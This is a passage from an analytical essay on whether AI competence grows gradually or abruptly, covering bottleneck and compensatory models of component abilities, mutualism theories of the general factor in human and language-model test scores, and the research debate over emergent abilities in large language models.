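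Having several routes to competence makes growth gradual only if the routes develop at different times or remain partial. If ten routes all improve together at a steady rate, the chance that at least one works climbs from 10 to 90 per cent while each route's own chance of working goes from about 1 to 21 per cent. This rise is exactly as fast as the one when all ten components have to work, because the same product rule applies, here to the chances of failure. The only difference is that the rise comes early, when every route is still poor.

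### Contortion or compensation?

Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds in AI "capability contortions" and discuss two. The first is using a long context window in place of lasting memory, an approach they consider inefficient, expensive and liable to overload the model's attention. The second is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's context. Developers use it partly because models often make up facts when they rely on what they learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues think retrieval hides two weaknesses: a model cannot reliably recall what it knows, and it has no memory of its own experiences that it can update. They conclude that contortions create a brittle illusion of generality and can lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

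Defenders of the compensatory view can reply that a successful workaround is compensation. In Amodei's example, a new engineer needs six months to understand a codebase, while a model reads it into its context and starts work. If the resulting software is equally good, how the worker learned the code hardly matters to overall competence.

Some of the complaints about cost and attention are also out of date. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text,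 which made the better workaround cheaper too. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent on OpenAI's test of recall from texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens (word fragments). Still, these are OpenAI's results for its own models, and finding items in a long text is much easier than learning from months of work.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is sceptical of Astra's 99.9 per cent. The model's weights were the same in both of ARC Prize's tests, so the article attributes the difference in scores to the harness, the software around the model. This is a fair objection to using the higher score to rank models, but it also counts in favour of the compensatory view, because the system did far better with no change to the model.

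Reynolds proposes to separate contortion from compensation by weakening the support and then removing it. In his made-up example, two systems both score 80 per cent on retrieval with full support. One falls to 45 when its context window shrinks and to 20 without it, which he calls contortion. The other falls only to 70 when someone corrupts its database and to 65 without it, so he counts its support as an extension of a real ability. The test is a good measure of how much a system depends on its support, but a poor measure of whether the support works. A very short-sighted driver would fail it without glasses and may still drive perfectly well with them. The driver's dependence matters little in practice because glasses rarely break, though it would matter more with a support that broke often.

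Hendrycks and colleagues want to know which abilities a model has, so they are right to look for the weaknesses that workarounds hide. But the performance of the whole system, including its failures when a workaround breaks down, matters more for predicting how overall competence will grow.

### The chess puzzles that nobody checked

Most of these routes depend on someone or something noticing that the usual route has failed. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) calls this ability metacognition, meaning monitoring and correcting one's own performance. The paper argues that competent adults with uneven abilities use it to compensate for their weaknesses. It gives the example of a procrastinating student who gets a D on a midterm and then works twice as hard.

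Their main illustration is an AI agent that failed to compensate. They asked three leading models from late 2025, ten times each, to write a web application with three chess puzzles, each winnable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but none could do the whole task reliably. Most often the puzzles were impossible. In one, it was White's turn and Black was already in check, which cannot happen in a legal game.

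Mineault and colleagues then worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and gave it feedback over several rounds. The agent was weak at inventing chess positions but excellent at programming. It could have compensated for the weakness by writing code to check whether each position was legal, using a chess library its program had already loaded. It never did this and kept repeating the strategy that had failed.

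It is only one task, and Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to manage it. Newer models have done similar things elsewhere. In ARC Prize's tests with the PRO-LONG log, for example, Astra wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened in the game. But ARC-AGI-3 shows an agent the result of every move, whereas an illegal chess puzzle looks fine until someone checks it.

Mineault and colleagues also look for signs of recovery from error in METR's data on the length of task that models can complete. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, then the tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time would be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. Models since GPT-4 have a ratio of about 0.2, and people have one of about 0.04. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly on very long tasks. On the curves that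 Mineault and colleagues fit, a task ten times as long as the one completed half the time has these chances of success:

| | Ratio of lengths | Chance of success at ten times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of a fatal mistake | 0.32 | 0.1% |
| Models since GPT-4 | 0.2 | 4% |
| People | 0.04 | 20% |

From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in 2026, the length of task that models complete half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio did not clearly change. Mineault and colleagues infer that models now make fewer mistakes per step but are not much better at recovering from them. This is plausible but shaky, because the same pattern can arise without any recovery. If some tasks are much riskier than others of the same length, the risky ones account for most of the early failures, and the average risk falls along the curve.

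### Where substitution runs out

Compensating for a weak component takes more and more resources as that component's strength approaches zero. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $r$ on each attempt, and a perfect checker recognises a correct answer. The model then needs $\ln(0.1)/\ln(1-r)$ attempts, rounded up, for a 90 per cent chance of success.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for 90% |
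|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

For small $r$ this is roughly $2.3/r$, so each tenfold drop in ability requires ten times as many attempts. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds a related limit in a simplified mathematical model, where generating more candidate answers is a better use of computing power than further training only if the task is easy enough and the system can score answers well. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

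Substitution can also work better in one direction than in the other. ARC Prize found that when Astra could carry forward only its own notes, more reasoning made up for some of the missing memory. Its score rose from 17.5 per cent at the low setting for reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum, although, oddly, it scored 35.2 per cent with the setting at "none". When its reasoning state was preserved and its conversations were condensed, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. Better retention thus made up almost completely for less reasoning, but even the maximum reasoning effort left a large gap when retention was poor.

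A more serious limit is that all the routes may depend on being able to check answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that extra thinking by a small model is most likely to beat a larger model on hard problems whose answers can be verified. For ambiguous or open-ended tasks, there may be no easy way to check an answer, so a better model may be the only option.

The redundancy formula can include this requirement. Suppose a system tries three routes in turn, each of which works half the time, and moves on to the next only if it notices that the last one failed. If it notices a failure with probability $v$, and never mistakes a success for a failure, its chance of success is

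$$P = 0.5 + 0.25v + 0.125v^2.$$

| Chance of noticing a failure | One job succeeds | Ten jobs in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.5% | 26% |
| 50% | 66% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |

A system that never notices its failures gets no benefit from the second and third routes. This may be tolerable on a single job, but over ten jobs it is nearly as bad as having no competence. Noticing failure therefore behaves much like a bottleneck, even though the routes are perfect substitutes for one another.

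Together, these limits favour the mixed rule from the first section, in which components compensate for one another once each reaches a viability threshold, or floor. The rule is more plausible if only some components have a floor. Suppose reasoning, knowledge and memory have no floors and are at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while the ability to notice failure has a floor of 0.3. When that ability reaches 0.3, competence jumps from 0 to 0.55, the average of all four. After that, an extra 0.1 in any component adds 0.025 to competence, and growth is as gradual as the compensatory view predicts.

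Real floors are probably less sharp, and a limit on the number of attempts is enough to create one. A system that can make 230 attempts succeeds 2 per cent of the time if each attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of success, 21 per cent of the time at 0.1 per cent, and 90 per cent of the time at 1 per cent. The system therefore goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding while the component's success rate per attempt rises by less than one percentage point. Cheaper computing power lowers this kind of floor by allowing more attempts, but it cannot help a system that cannot recognise a correct answer.

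On the mixed model, much of the argument about AI's missing memory is about the minimum each job requires. ARC-AGI-3 seems to require little memory in the model's weights, because Astra solved almost everything with outside support. Patel thinks his own work requires more. He says language models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from his interview transcripts, but he can't help them improve over the months as he would a human employee, so he still hires people. Amodei guesses that within one to three years AI will match a video editor who has worked for Patel for six months.

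## A third view: the components help one another grow

The bottleneck and compensatory views both treat the components as improving independently before an aggregation rule combines them. But components may help one another improve. A child who reads a lot learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In the notation of the first section, this is a claim about the growth terms $dx_i/dt$, and it is compatible with any aggregation rule. It matters for the threshold question because it could explain why several components would become adequate at about the same time, as one version of the bottleneck argument requires.

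### Why people who do well on one test do well on others

The idea comes from research on human intelligence. People with large vocabularies also tend to be better than average at rotating shapes in their heads, although the two tasks seem to have little in common. Scores on all mental tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. The pattern gives rise to a general factor, a single statistical dimension that usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores across many different tests. Such a factor follows mathematically whenever all the correlations are positive, so researchers need to explain the correlations rather than the factor itself.

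Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in 1904, thought that a single "mental energy" caused it. Later candidates include mental speed and the efficiency of nerve signals, but none explains more than part of the pattern. The condition of the brain's white matter, which Kovacs and Conway consider promising, explains about 10 per cent of the variation in the general factor. They also point out that brain damage can impair spatial ability without impairing verbal ability, or the reverse, which is hard to explain if people use the same general ability for both. Defenders of a single cause can reply that the damage affects only narrower abilities beneath the general one.

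Kovacs and Conway propose instead that different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes. Almost every test uses executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and suppressing a wrong answer, while only some use spatial or verbal processes. For example, a test might ask which number continues the series 2, 4, 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as the possible answers. Most people think of 16 at once, and have to suppress it before they can find a rule that gives 14. Suppressing 16 is an executive process, even though psychologists would classify the puzzle as numerical reasoning.

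Their formula for the chance of solving a puzzle combines the two simpler views. Let $S_d$ be the total amount by which a person's processes in domain $d$ exceed what the puzzle demands of them. Then

$$P = \prod_d \frac{1}{1+e^{-S_d}}.$$

Processes within a domain add up, so one spatial process can compensate for another, but the chances of coping with each domain's demands multiply. Someone with a spatial total of 1 and an executive total of −2 has a 73 per cent chance of coping with the puzzle's spatial demands and a 12 per cent chance of coping with its executive demands, and so a 9 per cent chance of solving it. Raising the spatial total to 5 increases the chance of solving the puzzle only to 12 per cent, whereas raising the executive total to 2 increases it to 64 per cent. Executive processes are therefore a bottleneck for many different tests, and people who are weak in them do badly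 on all of those tests.

On this theory the general factor summarises several abilities, much as socioeconomic status summarises income and education, and the factor causes nothing. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply by other psychologists, suggests that the theory may be right about the biology but that psychologically the factor is probably a single trait.

### Growth by mutual help

Process overlap theory describes how abilities combine in a test. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, instead explain the correlations between abilities by how the abilities grow. In their theory, mutualism, the abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each supports the development of the others. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn use short-term memory more efficiently.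 This fits the evidence from brain damage, because two abilities that helped each other develop need not depend on each other afterwards.

They borrow their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_ix_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_ix_i}{K_i}\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}x_j.$$

The first part is ordinary S-shaped growth, in which $a_i$ sets the speed and $K_i$ is the level component $i$ would reach alone. The second part is the help component $i$ gets from the others, where $M_{ij}$ is the strength of the help from component $j$.

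With two components that have the same $a$ and $K$ and help each other with strength $m$, growth stops when

$$x_1 = K + mx_2 \quad\text{and}\quad x_2 = K + mx_1.$$

Substituting one into the other gives $x_1 = x_2 = K/(1-m)$, as long as $m$ is below 1. If the components also start level, both follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax\left(1-\frac{(1-m)x}{K}\right),$$

which is again an S-shaped curve, but with a higher ceiling. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes $\ln(81)/a$, or about $4.4/a$, whatever the value of $m$. Mutual help makes the rise larger without making it shorter.

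The last column below gives the correlation between the two components across a population in which people's values of $K$ for the two are unrelated and equally spread out.

| Strength of help, $m$ | Final level | Time from 10% to 90% | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $K$ | $4.4/a$ | 0 |
| 0.25 | $1.33K$ | $4.4/a$ | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | $2K$ | $4.4/a$ | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | $10K$ | $4.4/a$ | 0.99 |

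Fairly weak help is thus enough to produce the correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 that are typical of human tests. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, drawing the abilities' values of $K$ independently. Without mutual help, the correlations were close to zero. When each ability helped every other with a strength of only 0.05, the correlations were around 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the scores well, although nothing in the simulation corresponded to that factor.

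In the model, components don't have to reach a threshold before they grow. A component that starts just above zero grows however weak its partner is, and its final level doesn't depend on its starting level. Van der Maas and colleagues use this to explain why scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18.

The result is more sensitive to how strongly the components help one another. With 16 equal components, the final level is $K/(1-15m)$, which is four times $K$ when the strength $m$ is 0.05 and ten times $K$ when it is 0.06. When $m$ reaches 1/15, growth never stops, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction". No real ability grows without limit, so the equation cannot be right in that range. But small improvements in how well components support one another could still have large effects.

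The choice of aggregation rule also matters less when components help one another grow. Suppose one component would reach 1 alone and the other only 0.2. With $m$ at 0.5, they reach 1.47 and 0.93. The minimum rises from a third of the average to nearly four fifths, so a bottleneck model and a compensatory model give much more similar estimates of overall capability.

### When mutual help creates a threshold

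A true threshold requires a different kind of dependence, in which each component decays unless the other supports it. Consider

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -0.4x_1 + \frac{x_2^2}{1+x_2^2}, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -0.4x_2 + \frac{x_1^2}{1+x_1^2}.$$

Each component loses 40 per cent of its level per unit of time. The help from its partner is negligible when the partner is weak and levels off at 1 when the partner is strong. This illustration uses convenient numbers and is not fitted to data about people or machines.

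If the two components are equal, both follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.4x + \frac{x^2}{1+x^2}.$$

The level stays constant when $x$ is 0, 0.5 or 2. The last two values are the solutions of $0.4x^2 - x + 0.4 = 0$. We can find out what happens near each level by comparing loss and help on either side of it.

| Level | Loss | Help | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.06 | falls |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | balanced |
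| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | rises |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | balanced |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.90 | falls |

The states at 0 and 2 are stable, because the level returns to them after a small disturbance. The balance at 0.5 is a tipping point. A pair of components that starts at 0.51 reaches 1.8 after about 25 units of time, while a pair that starts at 0.49 has by then fallen below 0.01. Even here the rise is gradual, since the pair takes about 9 units to get from 0.51 to 0.6 and another 16 to reach 1.8.

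A strong component can sometimes make up for a missing one by helping it grow. If the first starts at 2 and the second at 0, the first declines at first, but it raises the second quickly enough that both end at 2. If the first starts at only 0.9, both decline to 0. The threshold therefore applies to the two levels together, whereas in the bottleneck view each component has to reach its own viability threshold.

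A system like this also shows hysteresis: its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Suppose both components start at zero and a teacher gives each a constant amount of outside help. If the help is 0.04, they stall at about 0.17. If it is 0.05, they take about 30 units of time to reach 0.5, and then only 11 more to reach 1.8. If the teacher then stops helping, both still settle at 2. They would collapse only if something drained more than 0.11 per unit of time from each. An observer who saw only the levels would see a long flat stretch followed by a fast rise, as on the bottleneck view, even though the rise did not depend on adding a last missing part.

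Ecologists know of sudden shifts like this in food webs, and van der Maas and colleagues believe they also occur in cognitive development. They also mention a less drastic dependence, modeled by the psychologist Paul van Geert. In his model, the ceiling of one process depends on the level of another, so the dependent process doesn't start to grow until the basic one has developed far enough.

AI systems probably don't have a tipping point of this kind, because a trained model's abilities don't fade with disuse the way a person's French does. The nearest equivalent is that further training on one skill can damage another.

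### One factor in language models

If the components help one another grow, AI systems that are good at one thing should be good at others, and on the whole they are. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed public leaderboard scores for 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, more than it does in people.

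Part of the difference may come from the tests. None of them measured spatial ability, and the three knowledge tests were so alike that they correlated at 0.98 or more. The tests were also longer and more reliable than human ones, which raises correlations. Ilić and Gignac doubt that similarity explains everything, since even the purely verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. But their original model, with four narrower abilities under the general one, produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they settled on a model with one narrower factor that combined knowledge and reading.

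Other studies differ on how much a single factor captures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which found three separable factors and an average correlation of 0.56. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad dimensions such as reasoning into several distinct skills.

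In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asks whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but 58 per cent of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor explained 90 per cent of the variation in these 19 models' scores. He then dropped the science benchmark and analysed four periods separately.

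| Period | Models | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92 to 64 per cent as specialisation. In 2023, every laboratory was building larger models of the same kind, so all abilities rose together. Later, some concentrated on reasoning or tool use, and a model's score on one test predicted its score on another less well. If so, general ability in AI is becoming less of a single quantity as it grows. Kovacs and Conway expect something similar in people, because in groups with stronger executive processes, those processes are less often the reason for failure, so differences between specific abilities show more.

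But the last figure is very weak evidence. Even if four models' scores on four tests were unrelated, the first factor would account for at least half of the variation on average, because there are so few models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period, the first factor accounted for 64 per cent or more of the variation in one shuffle in twenty. He acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test, and a second factor didn't stand out from chance in any of the groups he could test. When he added models one at a time and analysed them all together, the first factor never accounted for less than 90 per cent of the variation on the four benchmarks.

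He puts more weight on a smaller fall, from 92 to 77 per cent on the five benchmarks between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Later models are better at nearly everything, which inflates every correlation, but he argues that models within one period are too close in time for this to matter. That is reasonable for the third period, which lasted six months, but the second lasted a year, so general improvement may have inflated the 92 per cent figure more than the 77. The tests may also have contributed, because as models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between their scores shrink and become a poor measure of ability, which weakens correlations.

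### Correlated growth without mutual help

The existence of a strong general factor is the more robust finding. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from all 19 models, one factor still explained 77 per cent. But this doesn't show that the components help one another grow. Suppose that reasoning and knowledge both improve with more computing power and better training data, but have no effect on each other. If each correlates at 0.85 with this common cause, they will correlate with each other at $0.85^2$, or 0.72, about the average that Ilić and Gignac found.

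Model size is one such common cause, but it cannot be the only one. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. If two tests each correlated with size at 0.54 and had no other link, they would correlate with each other at only 0.29. The quality and amount of training data could explain much of the rest. Krakauer notes that laboratories train their models on overlapping collections of text and optimise them for the same benchmarks.

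More data of the same kind will not settle the matter. Van der Maas and colleagues show that in some cases, including their simulation with equal mutual help, mutualism predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single underlying ability. Even where mutual help exists, the correlations don't reveal its direction. In another of their simulations, one process correlated most strongly with the general factor when it helped all the others most, and again when they reversed the influences so that it received the most help. Common causes also weaken Bakshi's proposed test of whether progress on one requirement carries over to another, because two abilities could easily correlate above Bakshi's limit of 0.7 without any carrying over. (For a similar reason, correlated components make bottleneck and compensatory rules hard to tell apart.)

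Correlations can also miss an essential component altogether. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a puzzle with coloured triangles, where anyone who cannot distinguish the colours has to guess. People with normal sight all have enough colour vision for the puzzle, so it explains none of the differences in their scores. The same happens when everyone lacks a component. If none of the models in a study can store new memories, memory cannot show up in the general factor, however much it limits all of them.

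Better evidence comes from checking whether one component improves when others do. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, memory storage stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with no visible help from the improvement in other abilities. The mutualism equation allows for this only when a component is at exactly zero. Growth in the equation is proportional to a component's own level, so a component at zero stays there however strong the others become. In that case, mutual help can speed up the growth of memory only after developers have built some form of it by other means.

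## Is the abruptness real? Evidence from AI systems

All three views allow competence to rise suddenly under some conditions, so it matters whether this ever happens. Researchers have argued about this for language models since 2022, when they compared models of different sizes and found that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in the larger ones.

### How 137 abilities appeared and then seemed to vanish

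Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) trace the dispute in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. One of the clearest early cases of an abrupt gain was three-digit addition, which Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next word, fell smoothly as their size increased.

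Jason Wei and colleagues looked for the same pattern across many tasks. They plotted accuracy against model size and training compute for five families of models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, and listed 137 abilities that they called emergent. They counted an ability as emergent if it rose from near chance and nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve from smaller models. But they also noticed that loss on the same tasks often improved smoothly while accuracy jumped.

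In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the scoring. They rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems. Accuracy gives no credit if any digit is wrong, so they used token edit distance instead, which counts how much of an answer must change to make it correct. On this measure, larger models did steadily better. When they used more test questions, they also found that small models that had appeared to score zero were getting a few answers right. They also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable score.

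Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, and each new model is ten percentage points better at every step than the one before. If an answer gets credit only when every step is right, a model's chance of getting credit is the product of its success rates on the ten steps, as in the bottleneck view.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that a 100-question test finds no fully correct answer |
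|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% | 6% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 35% | almost 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 100% | 0 |

With partial credit, each model scores one step higher than the one before it. Without it, the second model gains half a percentage point and the last gains 65. Someone who tested only the first two models on a hundred questions would quite likely see no correct answers and conclude that the models lacked the ability.

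Ganguli's addition scores fit this explanation fairly well. If a correct sum needs three independent correct digits, the models got 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right. Per-digit accuracy therefore rose by about 64 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models, and by about 44 between the last two, so it grew no faster over the range where accuracy on whole sums rose most. Three models are a very small sample, and carrying errors mean the digits aren't fully independent, but the jump in accuracy on whole sums doesn't require a sudden change inside the model.

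A strict pass mark can produce a jump even when a task needs only one component. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a model as having a continuous hidden score $Z$ on each question, while the benchmark records only how often that score exceeds a pass mark $\tau$:

$$A = P(Z > \tau).$$

If $Z$ follows a bell curve, $A$ rises from 16 to 84 per cent as the average of $Z$ rises by two standard deviations. When the questions are very similar, the standard deviation is small, and a slight improvement is enough for the model to pass most of them. The same improvement raises $A$ much less on a more varied test. The steepness of a benchmark curve therefore depends partly on how similar the benchmark's questions are.

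### Does partial credit miss the point?

Critics of Schaeffer and colleagues reply that success on the whole task can be what matters. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten still reaches the wrong person. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, make the same complaint with 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 are the same edit distance from the correct answer, 21, though 22 is much closer in value. They argue that anyone can invent a smooth score for a task, but a score that ignores the task's structure is a poor measure of progress in learning it.

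This reply is right about usefulness. If people need exact answers, a calculator becomes useful suddenly, even if its individual digits had been improving gradually. But scoring with partial credit gives advance warning of the jump, which exact-answer accuracy doesn't. The rescoring therefore weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable more than the claim that they are abrupt.

Berti and colleagues also criticise the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to survey BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a result as emergent only if the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times the median gap between the scores of neighbouring model sizes. In Berti and colleagues' example, four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get a value of only 8.5, despite the 70-point jump at the end. They suggest that values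 above 20 might also count as emergent, but their example would still fall below that threshold.

### Jumps that survive smooth scoring

A better objection is that some jumps remain with continuous scores. Wei and colleagues had already found a few, including in translation from French and in a task about the periodic table. Du and colleagues (2024) followed three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and measured the probability that each gave to the correct answer in multiple-choice exams. This probability still jumped when the model's overall loss fell below a certain level, largely regardless of its size.

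Random variation between training runs can also make a smooth trend look like a jump. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on counting and addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting weights, yet they tended either to learn the task or to fail, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose smoothly with size. The researchers found a similar split in continuous scores when they retrained parts of larger language models on exam questions.

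Most developers train only one model of each size. Suppose that the chance of success at five sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. A developer with one model at each size would have a 57 per cent chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes after it. The leap between those individual models would be real, but it would exaggerate the effect of size.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models at the moment of a jump. They used Pythia, a family of small public language models with ten training runs at each size and copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model read a list ending in 9, then the same list without its last item, and had to predict the 9. The probability it assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and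 the next. For most of training, those copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. Some of the smallest models never learned the task.

The cause was a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on when it predicts the next one. A model has many attention heads, and repeating the list requires one that looks at the previous item and another that finds what to copy. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it, which recovered most of the improvement.

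This is good evidence of a bottleneck inside the model. The other parts the ability needed were already in place, and supplying the missing part produced the ability early. But adding the patterns of fewer heads gave a smaller improvement, so the missing part wasn't a single all-or-nothing component. Baherwani and colleagues also point out that their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks were simple.

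The researchers could control the cause more precisely in an artificial task, where a network had to work out which cells in a row determine each new cell. With long rows, the network made no progress for thousands of training steps and then improved suddenly. When they nudged its attention towards the right cells, the delay shrank to about 100 steps, however long the row was.

Some sharp transitions have causes other than a missing ability. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The transition appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy. Gu and colleagues attribute it to how a model divides its limited capacity between the two sources.

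There is now fairly wide agreement that the scoring explains some of the jumps but not all. Berti and colleagues reach that conclusion, as does *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which adds that nobody yet knows which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Sharp transitions are hard to find across large populations of models. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed leaderboard scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sudden rise with size on any of the twelve. But these models came from many developers with different training methods, which would blur any jump that occurred at a different size in each family.

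David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025) think benchmark curves cannot settle the matter. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers had found a simple internal mechanism that explains it. Berti and colleagues say nobody has yet looked for such a mechanism for most of Wei's 137 abilities.

### Networks small enough to control

In small artificial worlds, researchers can choose the component capabilities themselves. Okawa and colleagues trained an image generator on large red circles and three variants, which each changed either size, colour or shape. At around the 20th pass through the data, the generator could draw new combinations that differed from the nearest training pictures in one property, such as a small blue circle. Small blue triangles, which were also not in the training data, differed in two properties and took about twice as long. The same order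 appeared when the team added background colour as a fourth property. It held only partly for photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the components.

The order in which a network learns can therefore depend on how far a task is from anything in its training data. The way components are paired in the data also matters. In another experiment, the only small shapes in the training pictures were triangles. When the researchers asked for small circles, the generator drew small triangles, and further training on some of the missing combinations didn't correct this error.

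Language models have also learned simple combinations before larger ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a small model that was trained on number puzzles and rewarded for correct solutions. The researchers removed every puzzle that required the pattern A/B + C, along with the four-number patterns built from it. The model still learned the short pattern, and then the longer ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that a model needs separate skills to form new combinations, but must also be trained on examples that combine them. Rydel proposes that a combination becomes available when the model has learned the relations it depends on from the training facts. On this account, the same learning process could produce gradual progress, sudden insight or lasting failure, depending on the data.

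Lubana and colleagues trained a small transformer on an invented language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties in ten classes. A noun could take properties only from its own class, so a telephone, for instance, could not walk. They trained the model to write sentences, unscramble them and build them from given words.

The model that Lubana and colleagues trained learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its grasp of which verbs can connect which nouns went from almost nothing to perfect, and soon afterwards it suddenly got better at unscrambling. It learned rules about descriptions, such as which things can be tall, last. Lubana and colleagues conclude that a jump in performance on one task is often a side effect of learning a broader structure. They propose calling an ability emergent only when several tasks improve together because the model has learned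 such a structure.

They explain the last stage by percolation, the sudden appearance of a giant cluster when enough random links connect a map. Here nouns and properties take the place of towns, and each pairing in the training data is a link. A model that has read that men are tall, men walk and lawyers are tall can infer that lawyers walk. When there are few links, the model can do little more than memorise. With $E$ nouns and $K$ properties, large clusters start to form once the number of different pairings reaches about

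$$\sqrt{E \times K}.$$

For a class of 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairings. Four times as many properties would require twice as many links. In the experiments, adding properties delayed the transition, and Lubana and colleagues report that their model predicts the shift. But the transition was only a change of slope. Performance on descriptions then rose slowly, from about 15 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent, in step with the logarithm of the amount of data.

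This network showed signs of both a bottleneck and compensation. It did poorly at the other tasks until it had learned the grammar, as a bottleneck model predicts. But the links between nouns and properties can substitute for one another, like the roads and railways in the first section. The network can connect lawyers with walking through "tall" or through some other shared property.

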